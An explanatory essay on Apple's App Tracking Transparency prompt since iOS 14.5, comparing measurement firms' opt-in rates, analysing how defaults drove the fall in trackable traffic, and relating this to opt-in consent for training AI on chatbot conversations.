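# Opt-in tracking consent on the iPhone since iOS 14.5, and what it suggests about opt-in consent for training AI on user conversations

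## What did iOS 14.5 change, and what counts as consent?

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) is Apple's rule for apps on the iPhone, iPad and Apple TV, and the pop-up that implements it. An app must ask people for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. Apple began enforcing the rule on 26 April 2021 with iOS 14.5, an update to the iPhone's operating system, and most people who have seen the pop-up since then have refused.

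Chat training, the use of people's chatbot conversations to train or improve AI models, raises a similar question, and AI companies currently have different terms for it. Tracking is a natural comparison because in both cases a company wants to reuse data that people produced while doing something else, and because Apple moved a very large number of users from one default to the opposite one. The comparison bears on how many people would agree to chat training if a company had to ask and, separately, on how meaningful their consent would be.

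### The advertising identifier and the old opt-out

Each iPhone and iPad has an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. Apple introduced it with iOS 6 in September 2012, according to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026). Before ATT, apps could read the code by default. *Appendix I* to an interim report by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gives a good account of what companies did with it.

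Suppose a game studio buys an advertisement in a news app. Both apps contain software development kits (SDKs), code from outside firms that reports what users do. The SDK in the news app reports that a phone with a certain IDFA displayed the ad. The SDK in the game reports that a phone with the same IDFA installed the game, and perhaps that its owner later bought something in it. The studio matches the two reports to learn that the ad worked, which is called attribution. Matching reports across many apps produces a profile of the phone's owner, which advertisers use to decide whom to show the next ad. This is called targeting. Neither practice requires a name or an email address. The CMA notes that the method suits phones better than desktop computers because a phone usually has one user, and that results came back within hours, so an advertiser could change a campaign while it ran.

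People had a way to object from 2012 on, a setting called Limit Ad Tracking. By the time ATT arrived, switching it on replaced the IDFA with a string of zeros, which is useless for telling one phone from another, and so ended personalised advertising in all third-party apps. But it was off until the owner found it. The CMA passes on a figure of roughly 20% of iOS users who had switched it on. That figure comes from the glossary of Adjust, a firm that sells advertising measurement, and it is best taken as a rough size. (Rijo describes the setting as one that "few users touched", and one in five isn't quite few.)

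Apple announced ATT on 22 June 2020 at its developer conference and planned to require it on iOS 14. On 3 September it postponed the requirement to early 2021. Apple's *Details for app privacy questions now available* (2020) attributes the delay to developers needing time to make changes, while Rijo attributes it to objections from developers and advertisers. Both can be true. iOS 14.0 already included the software for asking, so for some months apps could show the prompt but didn't have to. Apple's *Get ready for AppTrackingTransparency* (2021) then confirmed that the requirement would apply to every app from the public release of iOS 14.5. MacRumors' *Apps Must Adhere to App Tracking Transparency Rules* (2021) gave the date, Monday 26 April, six days ahead.

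### The prompt, step by step

The developer first writes a purpose string, a short explanation of the request that appears inside the prompt. In Apple's 2022 developer talk *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a privacy engineer asks developers to keep the string clear and concise. An app with no purpose string crashes when the prompt comes up.

The app then calls a function that brings up the system's alert, at a moment the developer chooses. Developers may first show a screen of their own that makes the case for agreeing, as long as it is open about how they will use the data. According to Apple's *requestTrackingAuthorization(completionHandler:)*, the alert appears only while the app is active on the screen and no other permission request is waiting. If the app calls the function at any other time, the user sees no alert and the app has to ask again.

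The alert opens with a question whose wording the developer cannot change. Kaspersky's *App Tracking Transparency on Apple devices* gives it as "Allow [app] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" The alert also shows the purpose string and two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track".

iOS stores the answer and does not show the prompt for that app again unless the person deletes the app and reinstalls it. The answer covers that app alone, so a yes to one of a company's apps gives it no permission in another. After a refusal the developer may still offer a shortcut to the page in Settings where the person can change the answer. The single ask, in other words, limits the pop-up more than it limits the asking.

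An app can look up at any time where it stands with a given user. There are four possible states, which Apple's *trackingAuthorizationStatus* documents for developers:

- Not determined: the person has not yet answered this app's request, possibly because the app never made one.
- Restricted: someone else controls the setting, such as a parent or the organisation that manages the device, and has blocked tracking.
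- Denied: the answer is no.
- Authorised: the answer is yes.

Only the last of these lets an app read the IDFA. In the other three, an app that requests it gets the string of zeros that Limit Ad Tracking used to produce.

The iPhone also has a device-wide setting, "Allow Apps to Request to Track". When it is off, no app can show the prompt, and Apple treats every app that tries as if the person had tapped "Ask App Not to Track". A recorded refusal may therefore come from someone who turned the setting off, perhaps years ago, and never saw that app's prompt. Anyone calculating an acceptance rate has to decide whether to include these people, and whether to include people the app never asked.

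The prompt still works this way outside the European Union. Within the EU, iOS 27.2 introduced an alternative version in late October 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*). *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new version's buttons read "Allow" and "Reject", that Apple requires it in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and that apps anywhere in the EU may ask again after a year.

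### What Apple counts as tracking

Apple defines tracking more narrowly than everyday usage does. In 2021, *User Privacy and Data Use*, Apple's policy page for developers, defined it as combining what an app has learned about a person or device with what other companies have learned, online or offline, in order to target ads or measure how well they work. The definition also covered passing such data to a data broker, roughly a company that collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship.

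The 2022 talk illustrates what counts as tracking with a fictional app, Pal About, that finds places nearby. A user searches for waffles, and Pal About remembers the interest and later shows her an ad for a breakfast place. This isn't tracking. It also isn't tracking when the same company learns from a second app it owns that she likes tacos, combines the two records on its server and shows her an ad for a taco truck. Then a food delivery app from a different company shares her email address and the fact that she often orders at night. Pal About needs permission to use the email address to link this to her interest in waffles and advertise a restaurant with all-day breakfast.

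Whether an app must ask for permission therefore depends on corporate ownership, not on how sensitive the data is or how surprised the user would be. A company with many popular apps can learn a good deal about a person without showing the prompt, because iOS gives each developer a separate code, the Identifier for Vendors, for recognising a device across that developer's own apps. The CMA gives the example of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Apple benefits from the same rule. It states that its own advertising platform "does not track you", meaning that it does not link its data with third parties' data for advertising. Since iOS 15, released in September 2021, Apple has asked about its own personalised advertising on a separate screen, the Personalized Ads prompt.

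ATT does not cover an AI company that trains on conversations from its own chatbot, because the company is using its own data and is not using it for advertising. ATT is still relevant to chat training as evidence of how people respond to opt-in requests and as an example of rules for making them.

Apple's definition of tracking also excludes some uses of outside data. An app needs no permission if it links the data only on the phone and sends nothing off the phone that could identify the person, or if a data broker uses the data solely to combat fraud or check credit. Developers may not replace the IDFA with a scrambled (hashed) email address or phone number. They also may not "fingerprint" a phone, which means identifying it from details such as its configuration and network connection, even when the user has tapped "Allow". Developers are responsible for any outside code in their apps,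 including an analytics kit whose maker uses the data for advertising elsewhere.

When a user refuses, the operating system replaces the IDFA with a string of zeros, and the app can do nothing about it. The ban on hashed emails and fingerprints is a contract term, which Apple has to police by reviewing apps and rejecting those that break it. A refusal therefore blocks one identifier for certain but only obliges the developer not to use the others. The odd wording of the button, which has the user *ask* the app not to track, fits this arrangement fairly well.

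Apple also bars developers from withholding any of an app's functions from people who refuse tracking, and from rewarding people for agreeing. (The 2021 policy page cites clause 3.2.2(vi) of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* for this rule. That clause is blank in the 2025 edition, and Rijo now places the rule in 5.1.2(i).) We therefore can't infer from low acceptance under this rule how many people would agree in exchange for a discount or a better product.

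### Opt-in, opt-out and what makes a yes count

Under an opt-in rule, a company may use a person's data only if the person agrees, while under an opt-out rule it may use the data unless the person objects. The two rules differ only in how they treat people who do nothing, and in practice many people do nothing. An active choice requires the person to answer, with no option selected in advance, so nobody is opted in or out by inaction.

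Limit Ad Tracking was an opt-out. ATT is an opt-in for people an app never asks, because the app receives zeros instead of the IDFA until the user agrees. People who see the prompt make an active choice, since the alert appears over the app with two buttons, neither preselected. iOS 14.5 therefore reversed the default, put the question to people who would never have looked for a setting, replaced one device-wide decision with a decision for each app, and used the word "track" in the question. Comparing the IDFA's availability before and after April 2021 cannot by itself separate the effects of these changes.

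Informed consent is agreement by someone who knew the material facts, understood them and was free to refuse. Consent is nominal when a company records agreement from someone who didn't understand the request or had no real choice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the main European law on personal data, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Medical ethics puts more weight on whether the patient actually understood. Together, these give five tests of consent: disclosure, understanding, freedom to refuse, specificity and the ability to withdraw.

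Disclosure means that the request contains the facts that would matter to the decision, such as who gets the data and what they will do with it. ATT does moderately well here. Its fixed question states the central fact, that other companies are involved, in a dozen words. But it doesn't name those companies or mention data brokers, even though agreeing allows the app to share data with brokers. Any further disclosure depends on the purpose string, a short explanation written by the app's developer, who wants users to agree.

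A request can disclose everything and still not be understood. Acceptance figures include both people who understood the question and people who tapped "Allow" to make the box go away. Evidence of understanding therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as asking people afterwards what they think they agreed to.

ATT protects the freedom to refuse better than most consent requests do, because apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold functions from those who decline. It only partly meets the standard of specificity, which requires separate answers for separate uses. Each app must ask for its own permission, but a single yes within an app covers targeting, measurement and sharing with data brokers, with any number of partners, so a person can't accept one of these uses and refuse another.

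A user can withdraw permission in Settings at any time, and Apple tells developers to check the status at every launch and to track only while it is authorised. Withdrawal applies only to future tracking, so it does not erase the profile an advertising network has already built. The same problem is harder to solve when an AI model has already learned from a conversation.

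## How many people agreed to be tracked?

Published acceptance rates for the ATT prompt in 2025 and 2026 range from under 3% to 50%. Firms calculate the rate over different groups of people, which explains most of the spread. Differences in the countries and kinds of app they cover explain some of the rest, and a little has no good public explanation.

Nearly all the figures come from companies whose code sits inside other companies' apps. Flurry, which belonged to Verizon Media in 2021, supplies app analytics. Adjust, AppsFlyer, Branch and Singular help advertisers work out which ads led to which installs. These firms see a great many phones, but only through their customers' apps, which are not a random sample. They also sell services to advertisers, and that interest could favor either high or low rates, because high rates reassure customers that the old kind of measurement still works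 and low rates give them a reason to buy a newer kind. Singular (2026) reports the lowest rates and presents them as a reason to buy the newer kind.

### The figures in order of date

Flurry published the first widely quoted opt-in rates within weeks of the release of iOS 14.5. *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives them as 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide, from a sample of 2.5 million devices. Later in May 2021, *iOS 14 Opt-in Rate*, by Flurry's head of product management, Lundell, reported that the rate across all apps had risen from 11% to 15%, and that it was about a quarter in apps that had shown the prompt. The press mostly repeated the lower rates, which covered all apps.

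Branch found in July 2021 that people gave apps permission 25% of the time, according to The Star's *Facebook users said no to tracking. Now advertisers are panicking* (2021). IAPP (2021) reported this as 25% of iOS users having opted in, which is a different claim because the same person can allow some apps and refuse others.

Adjust has the longest rising series of opt-in rates. MediaPost's *Privacy Update* (2022) reports Adjust's figures of 16% for May 2021 and 25% for 2021 as a whole, from thousands of apps worldwide. MediaPost's *Privacy Update* (2023) adds 29% for the first quarter of 2023, as a share of users who had installed iOS 14.5. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) gives 34% for the second quarter of 2023, but as a share of users who saw the prompt. The change of denominator could account for most of that five-point rise, and the rate barely moved over the next two years. Adjust's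 annual report, *Mobile app trends* (2026), has the latest figures, 35% in the first quarter of 2025 and 38% in the first quarter of 2026, among users "who permit tracking requests". Adjust says its data may not reflect the whole market.

AppsFlyer's rates are the highest. In spring 2021, *ATT Opt-In Rates*, by Branch's head of product marketing, Bauer, cited AppsFlyer's global average of about 37% across roughly 550 apps. AppsFlyer (2024) and AppsFlyer (2025) both put the worldwide rate at 50%, and the 2025 release put France at just under 51% and Germany at 47%. Both releases call this a 10% increase since the launch. It is unclear whether that means ten percentage points, but neither reading implies a starting rate of 37%.

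Singular's rates have moved in the opposite direction. Singular measures the share of devices whose users agree the first time they open the app. *ATT opt-in rates 2024* (Koetsier, 2024) reports these rates from 2021 to mid-2024, and Koetsier (2025) continues them into the third quarter of 2025.

| Period | Adjust | Singular |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 16% | 19.4% |
| July 2021 | – | 26% |
| Q1 2023 | 29% | – |
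| Q2 2023 | 34% | – |
| Q2 2024 | 34.5% | just under 14% |
| Q2 2025 | 35% | 8.3% |
| Q3 2025 | – | 9.1% |
| Q4 2025 | – | 8% |
| Q1 2026 | 38% | 2.8% |

The rate sometimes rose during the decline. Singular's *Quarterly Trends Report Q3 2024* (2024) shows it rising 18% in one quarter. The last drop, from 8% to 2.8%, is hard to attribute to a change in users' behaviour, and the mix of apps or the method probably changed. Singular describes the first quarter of 2026 as broadly stable despite that drop. It also says that utility apps had been near the bottom for several quarters, although its report on the third quarter of 2025 put them among the leaders.

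A range of 11 to 15% is also cited in connection with the European competition cases against Apple. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, gives it as the range of reported rates after the launch, citing its own analysis of the French decision. The French competition authority's slides on the case, Autorité de la concurrence's *Sanction d’Apple pour la mise en œuvre du dispositif ATT* (2025), mention a "significant" fall in IDFA sharing but give no percentage. The range matches Lundell's two figures for all apps in May 2021 and may well come from them. Either way, it describes the period after launch and is a poor guide to 2026.

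### The same phones can give 45%, 27% or 11%

Suppose 1,000 people have the same app on their iPhones. The tracking prompt appears for 600 of them, and 270 tap "Allow". That is 45% of the people who saw the prompt and 27% of everyone with the app.

The published rates depend a good deal on how the remaining 400 people are counted. Suppose 180 of them have turned off the device-wide setting that lets apps ask, 70 have restricted devices, such as children's accounts, and the app hasn't yet asked the other 150. *iOS 14 Opt-in Rate* (Laziuk, 2021) gives Flurry's formula, which divides the number authorised by the number authorised plus the number denied. iOS records a refusal both for the 330 people who refused this app and for the 180 who turned off all requests, so Flurry can't separate the two groups. The formula gives 270 out of 780, or 35%.

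Now suppose the same people have nine other apps that never show the prompt. The device-wide setting applies to these apps too, so each adds 180 people to the denied group and nobody to the authorised group. Flurry counts a person once for every app, so the pooled rate is 270 out of 2,400, or 11%, even though 45% of the people who saw a prompt agreed to it.

Lundell found that in May 2021 apps had not yet asked 57% of their users for permission to track them. Bauer (2021) wrote in *Attribution After iOS 14.5* that some early opt-in rates were artificially low because they included apps that weren't showing the prompt. To correct for this, Flurry calculated a second rate using only apps in which more than 1% of users had authorised tracking, assuming that those apps must be showing the prompt.

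Even if every app asked, many users would never see the prompt, because they have turned off tracking requests for the whole device or their devices are restricted. Lundell measured this share in apps that had never shown the prompt, where a recorded refusal can only come from the phone's settings. He found 27% of users recorded as denied or restricted, which left 73% whom an app could ask. *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, by Rosenfelder for AppsFlyer, gives a similar estimate, with about 15% of users restricted and another 10 to 12% who had turned off requests.

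Rosenfelder puts the "true" rate at 40%, counting only people who see the prompt, and says it drops to 30% when everyone else is included. (AppsFlyer doesn't explain in its press releases how its 50% relates to either number.) He prefers 40% because advertisers couldn't target the excluded people before ATT either. That is a reasonable way to measure what advertisers lost. But as a measure of how many people agree, it seems wrong to leave out those who turned the setting off, since they have refused every app at once. Children and others who aren't allowed to answer can reasonably be left out, and excluding only their restricted devices gives roughly 35%.

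Timing explains some of Singular's very low rates. If the app in the example showed its prompt to only 80 people when they first opened it, and 36% of those agreed, Singular's measure would be 2.9%, however the other 520 answered later. Koetsier acknowledges that eventual acceptance is higher than the first-open rate, though he thinks only slightly. He also advised developers in 2024 to wait until users know the app before asking, and any who did so lowered Singular's measure.

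Ad networks use another measure, the share of ad impressions that carry an IDFA. Bauer put it at about 15 to 30% in spring 2021. Someone who sees fifty ads in a day counts fifty times, so the figure is useful for pricing ads but is a poor measure of how many people agreed.

### Matching an ad to an install takes two yeses

An advertiser can use the IDFA to connect an ad with an install only if the person has tapped "Allow" in both the app that showed the ad and the advertised app. If 45% agree in each app and the two answers are independent, about 20% of the people who saw both prompts allow tracking in both. Assuming independence is pessimistic because, as Rosenfelder observes, many people allow or refuse regardless of context. If everyone gave the same answer in both apps, the share would be 45%.

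Across all phones, including those that never show a prompt, the 27% in the example would fall to about 7% if people's choices in different apps were independent. Bauer measured the effect at the start of June 2021 by comparing installs on iOS 14.5 and later with installs on earlier versions, in apps that showed the prompt and ran ads. Device-level matching on the newer versions succeeded at about 6.5% of the rate on the earlier ones.

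According to the summary of the French Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02* (2025), Apple's ATT prompt does not produce valid consent under data protection law, so apps that track people have to show a second consent window. People need to refuse only once but must confirm their acceptance. Some people who tap "Allow" presumably don't confirm in the second window, but the ATT acceptance rate still counts them as having accepted.

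The advertising industry cares most about these compounded rates, and they explain much of its alarm. Chat training would require each user to give only one consent to one company, so these rates are the wrong comparison for it.

### Countries and kinds of app

AppsFlyer's opt-in rates for early 2024 were 53% in France and China, 47% in Germany, 46% in the United Kingdom, 44% in the United States, 39% in Poland and 31% in Sweden. Adjust's rates for the second quarter of 2025 ranged from 50% in Brazil and 49% in the United Arab Emirates down to 29% in Canada and 27% in Australia. These gaps of more than twenty points are large, given that Apple sets the same question everywhere. National attitudes may be one reason, but people in different countries also use different apps, and neither firm separates the two effects.

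French users seem consistently more willing than average to be tracked. Koetsier put their opt-in rate at over 30% in May 2021, when Singular's overall rate was 19.4%. Estimates for the United States are less consistent, with a rate a third of the world's in Flurry's first figures but only six points below it in AppsFlyer's.

Consent rates vary even more between kinds of app. In Singular's data for the second quarter of 2024, 38% of weather app users agreed when they first opened the app, compared with fewer than 5% for news and medical apps. The rate was 18.6% for games and 11.9% for other apps, but music games reached 35% while casino and trivia games were under 10%. Games also led in Adjust's data, at 39% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 34% for shopping apps and 26% for publications. Education apps were at only 14% in mid-2025.

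Koetsier thinks people agree when they know and like the brand. Adjust thinks players value personalised ads because that is how they find their next game. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Koetsier nor Adjust offers evidence of why people agreed. Someone impatient to start a game may also tap whichever button seems most likely to clear the screen, and if that button allows tracking, the tap counts the same as a considered yes.

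Adjust's overall rate of 38% is only one point below the rate for games, the highest category, even though several other categories are far lower. Either games make up most of what Adjust is averaging, or nearly all the other large categories are close to 39%. The first seems more likely, in which case the "industry average" mostly reflects people who play games on their phones.

### Why the rate rose

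Adjust's and Singular's opt-in rates both rose during 2021, and part of the early rise may reflect who had updated their phones. On 20 May 2021 only about 16% of iOS devices were running iOS 14.5 or 14.5.1, and Lundell thought their owners were probably more technically minded users who had sought out the update. By 22 June over 70% of devices had the new rule, according to Branch data in ETCentric's *Less Than One-Third of iOS Users Opt In to Tracking by Apps*. If the early updaters were warier of tracking than everyone else, which seems likely but isn't documented, the acceptance rate would have risen that summer even if nobody had become more willing to be tracked.

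Better prompts probably explain some of the later growth. Rosenfelder reports 45% acceptance when an app asks after the person has already done something in it, against 36% when it asks at the outset. He thinks this is because trust builds with use. It could equally be that people who dislike an app have stopped using it before the later prompt appears, and those who remain are more willing to accept. Adjust attributes the doubling of acceptance in education apps, from 7% in 2023 to 14% in 2025, to clearer screens before the prompt. These are comparisons between apps and over time, so they are much weaker evidence than experiments that vary only the wording.

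The evidence is mostly against the idea that the average rose because apps with poor rates stopped asking. AppsFlyer found in early 2024 that 84% of game developers and 68% of other developers used the prompt, both higher than at launch, and a year later it reported that adoption was still climbing. Wider use should, if anything, add apps with lower rates. But developers may be showing the prompt only to their more loyal users, which would also raise the average.

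The opt-in rate among people who see the prompt can also rise because reluctant people stop seeing it. Lundell predicted in 2021 that annoyed users would turn off requests altogether. Suppose 1,000 people see prompts and 350 of them, or 35%, agree to be tracked. If 80 of the 650 who refused then turn off the device-wide setting, the rate becomes 350 out of 920, or 38%. That equals Adjust's entire rise between early 2025 and early 2026, without anyone in the example becoming more willing to be tracked. We don't know whether this happened, because none of these firms has published a long series for the device-wide setting. Bauer saw the share of people using it fall slightly in May 2021, but that was a few weeks of data from people who updated early.

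The measurement firms' favourite explanation for the increase, that people have come to understand the exchange, doesn't fit the data well. AppsFlyer, for example, writes of "growing user confidence". If attitudes had warmed generally, we would expect a steady increase in every firm's data. But Adjust's rate moved by only one point between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and AppsFlyer's worldwide rate was the same in its 2024 and 2025 releases, while its French rate fell by about two points. Singular attributed the gains it saw in the last quarter of 2025 to design within particular categories, not to "broad changes in user sentiment". Gaming is the best evidence for a real shift. Adjust's rate there rose from 30% in 2021 to 36% in early 2023 and has risen slowly since, with Business Wire (2026) reporting an increase from 38% to 39% in the latest year among users who saw the prompt. Better timing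 and a shrinking pool of refusers could also explain this rise.

### Is "low uptake" accurate in 2026?

Whether uptake is low depends on whether the term describes people's answers or the number of phones that advertisers can track. Among people who see the prompt, somewhere between 38% and 50% now agree, in samples that probably lean towards games. Most people refuse in Adjust's data, and about half do in AppsFlyer's. Calling these rates low uptake is misleading, and the 4% figure from spring 2021 should no longer be used to describe how people answer when an app asks them.

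Counting people who have blocked all requests, around 30 to 35% is a better estimate, and the share of phones an app can track must be lower still if it hasn't asked everyone. Under the old opt-out, the comparable share was 70 to 80%, since an estimated 20 to 30% of users had switched on Limit Ad Tracking. The drop is large on any of these measures. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, an academic study, usefully separates the consent rate from the tracking rate when estimating such a drop. All the ATT figures date from the first quarter of 2026 or earlier, before Apple redesigned the prompt for Germany and some other EU countries, so they describe answers to the version that used the word "track".

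## How much of the fall was caused by the default?

The most careful measurement of the fall is *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, which Lennart Kraft, Bernd Skiera and Tim Koschella published in October 2023. They found that advertisers could track 73% of Apple ad traffic in the United States before ATT, when tracking was opt-out, and 18% after ATT made it opt-in. The change of default explains only part of this fall. The old default explains much of the 73%, but the new one explains less of the 18%, because most of the people who became untrackable had done something to refuse.

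### Nineteen countries and one change of rule

The data come from a demand-side platform, a company that buys advertising space for clients in automated auctions. Whenever an app has a space to fill, the platform receives a request that gives the phone's country, operating system and, on Apple devices, whether the app may track the owner. The data cover about 30 billion ad impressions a day in 19 countries, including Switzerland, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia. Koschella, one of the paper's three authors, runs the mobile advertising firm Kayzen and so had a commercial interest in the subject. This is a bigger concern for the paper's estimates of lost revenue than for its count of trackable phones.

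The tracking rate is the number of impressions offered on trackable Apple devices, divided by all impressions offered on Apple devices. Under ATT an impression is trackable only if the phone's owner is an adult, has not blocked tracking requests for the whole device, and has received and agreed to the app's request. Before ATT only the first two conditions applied, with Limit Ad Tracking as the device-wide switch. Because the rate counts impressions, people who see more ads count for more. Kraft and colleagues call their weighted impressions "users" for simplicity, and others who quote the result tend to leave out the weighting.

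ATT makes a good natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. Apple introduced the rule everywhere at once with a fixed question, so its application did not vary by country as it does with cookie banners. The operating system also enforced the rule from the first day by withholding the IDFA, whereas a privacy law may go unenforced for years.

Kraft and colleagues compared tracking rates from 1 to 25 April 2021, just before the change, with those from October 2021 to March 2022. They left out the summer because people were still updating their phones. By 1 October, 91% of American devices had iOS 14.5 or later, so the second period isn't limited to the early updaters who distorted the first industry figures. The American tracking rate was 55 percentage points lower in the second period. They used Android phones as a control group, since Google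 had not changed its rule. The Android rate was 93.7% on 1 April 2021 and 93.8% a year later, and adjusting for it gave a fall of 56 points on Apple devices. The cause was therefore specific to Apple, but Apple had changed more than the default.

Other writers often quote the American result as 72.6% before and 17.9% after. PPC Land reports those figures from a July 2026 paper by the economist Reinhold Kesler, and they fit the rounded 73% and 18% of the 2023 text. The research has since acquired a new title, *Granular Control and Privacy Decisions* (2024), and a fourth author, Bleier. Usercentrics' *Consent = Revenue* (2026), a marketing report by a firm that sells consent software, cites that version for the same 73% and 18%. (Comparing only the first and last days gives 74% and 17%.)

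The trackable share of traffic fell by 54.7 percentage points, or about 75% of its original level. 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, wrote that tracking rates had "decreased by nearly 55%", which confuses percentage points with percent. A 55% decrease would have left about 33% of the traffic trackable, nearly twice the actual share.

The fall was smaller in most other countries. It averaged 46 points and ranged from 24 in Indonesia to 59. The paper's closing summary mistakenly gives the Indonesian figure as the average.

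### The same default, different countries

In April 2023 the tracking rate ranged from 18% in Australia to 39% in Indonesia and averaged 28%. Unlike the measurement firms, Kraft and colleagues compared the same app across countries, using 986 large apps, so the mix of apps can't explain the differences. The default is also the same in every country, so something about the people or their circumstances must also contribute to the 21-point gap.

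Their proposed explanation is culture, which they measure with the scores that the psychologist Geert Hofstede and his co-authors gave each country on six dimensions. Tracking rates were higher in countries that score high on acceptance of hierarchy ("power distance") and on long-term orientation, and lower in countries that score high on individualism and on discomfort with uncertainty. Acceptance of hierarchy has the largest effect. A country that scores one standard deviation higher on it has a tracking rate about three points higher. They interpret this to mean that people used to deferring to authority are more willing to agree when an app asks.

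This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and seems much weaker than the evidence that countries differ. The regression has 10,555 observations, but they cover only 19 countries, and the cultural scores vary only between countries. Six scores fitted to 19 countries will pick up a lot of coincidence, and the reported margins of error, which group the data by app, don't allow for it. The effect of the "indulgence" score changes sign when the regression includes national income.

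### What the two rates imply about preferences

Suppose the two periods covered the same people, with unchanged preferences. Then 27.4% were untrackable even when tracking was the default, and 17.9% agreed to tracking when it was off by default. The remaining 54.7% were trackable only under the first rule. Their status followed the default, so we can't tell from either rate what they want. If we take the other two groups' choices at face value, the share of people who want tracking could be anywhere from 18% to 73%.

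Economists call this a bounds argument, because it gives limits instead of an estimate. It is useful against anyone who quotes one of the rates as the true level of consent, as an advertiser might with the 73% or a privacy campaigner with the 18%. Each would be counting the undecided people as being on their side. But some of the argument's assumptions fail in this case.

Not all of the 27.4% refused tracking, because about 7% of the traffic came from children's devices, on which Apple allowed no tracking under either rule. Among adults, 21% had switched tracking off under the opt-out, about 18% agreed to it under the opt-in, and the other 61% could be tracked under the opt-out but not under the opt-in. Excluding children's devices therefore widens the bounds.

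The two periods may also have covered different mixes of people and apps. If apps showed more ads to people they couldn't track, to make up for lower ad prices, the tracking rate would fall even if no one changed their answer to the tracking prompt. There is some evidence against this. According to PPC Land, Kesler collected about 600,000 reviews of iPhone apps in December 2021 and found little sign that users complained more about advertising after the change.

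Preferences may also have changed. The prompt presumably told many people for the first time that apps followed them into other companies' apps. Someone who learned this from the prompt and objected was acting on an opinion, perhaps a new one, rather than following a default. The paper gives an American tracking rate of about 27% under ATT, apparently from the 2023 data, but that sample covers only large apps, so it is hard to tell whether people had become more willing to be tracked.

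The calculation also assumes that nobody blocked tracking under the opt-out rule and then allowed it under the opt-in rule. Some people may have done so, because Limit Ad Tracking covered every app at once, while ATT lets people make an exception for an app they like. If all of the 17.9% who agreed to tracking under ATT had blocked it before, 72.6% would have followed the default under both rules and only 9.5% would have refused under both. That case is unrealistic, but any switching of this kind raises the first share and lowers the second, so 54.7% is a minimum for the first and 27.4% a maximum for the second.

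The bounds also assume that each person gives every app the same answer. Under ATT, a person can allow tracking in one app and refuse it in another, so the types in the calculation apply to pairs of a person and an app rather than to people.

Kraft and colleagues give several possible reasons why so few people had opted out before 2021. People may have thought turning tracking off wasn't worth the trouble, in which case their stated concern for privacy doesn't count for much. They may not have known the setting existed, in which case ATT helped them a good deal. Or they may have known about tracking but not how it could harm them, and then an opt-in does little for them unless it comes with an explanation. The tracking rates would be the same in all three cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

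### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists usually give three reasons why defaults are powerful. The simplest is that changing a setting takes effort, and people put it off even when they would prefer the alternative. Limit Ad Tracking was several menus deep, which is probably enough to explain why most people left it off.

A default can also look like advice. Someone unsure what to choose may assume that whoever set the default had a reason for it, and that most people are happy with it.

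The remaining reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. People judge losses relative to the default, so refusing feels like giving up relevant ads under an opt-out, while agreeing feels like giving up privacy under an opt-in.

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), by Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse, reports the classic experiment on privacy defaults. People who had filled in an online health survey were asked about receiving notices of further surveys. When they had to tick a box to receive the notices, 48% agreed, compared with 96% who ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to avoid them. By the same reasoning as before, the middle group is the difference, 48%. The two boxes also differed in wording, so a second experiment separated wording from default and found that each had its own effect.

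Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 default experiments with 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people agreeing. The effects varied widely, and in a few experiments the default did nothing or backfired. They were larger for consumer decisions than for environmental ones, and larger where people took the default as advice or as a reference point.

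Later work suggests that averages like this are too high, because journals more readily publish studies that find an effect. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, and found a moderate average effect, with defaults among the strongest. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a correction for publication bias, the average for all nudges fell to 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero. Effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may still work well. I don't think the correction shows that defaults are weak, since it averages them with reminders, labels and other nudges, but it is a good reason to treat 0.68 as an upper estimate for a typical default.

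By the same conversion, the American fall from 73% to 18% is an effect of about 1.4 standard deviations, twice the uncorrected average for defaults. The effect in the health survey experiment was larger, at about 1.8, so a default could in principle produce a change as large as the one on the iPhone. But it would have to be an unusually strong default, and Apple changed several other things at the same time.

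### Most people had to answer

Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe ATT as effectively shifting tracking from opt-out to opt-in. This usual description is correct about the rule but misleading about what happens on the phone, because people make an active choice at the prompt and the new default applies directly only to those whom the app has never asked. The default applies indirectly to people who have blocked all requests. They, or whoever set up the phone, acted once, and tracking is then off in each new app without any further action from them.

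Kraft and colleagues break down the American traffic on the first and last days of their data, which lets us count these groups. The table applies their rounded percentages to 1,000 impressions on Apple devices.

| Who saw the ad | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Children, whom no app may track | 70 | 70 |
| Adults who had switched off tracking, or requests to track, for the whole device | 195 | 428 |
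| Adults whom the app had not asked | – | 35 |
| Adults who refused the app's request | – | 299 |
| Adults whom the app could track | 735 | 168 |

The number of trackable impressions fell by 567. Of these, 299 come from people who saw the prompt and refused, which is 53% of the fall. A further 233, or 41%, come from the increase in device-wide blocking. Only 35, or 6%, come from people who took no action and whom the new default alone protected. (Lundell's finding that apps had not yet asked 57% of users in May 2021 is no contradiction. It dates from the first weeks and covers all kinds of apps, whereas apps that live on advertising have every reason to ask.)

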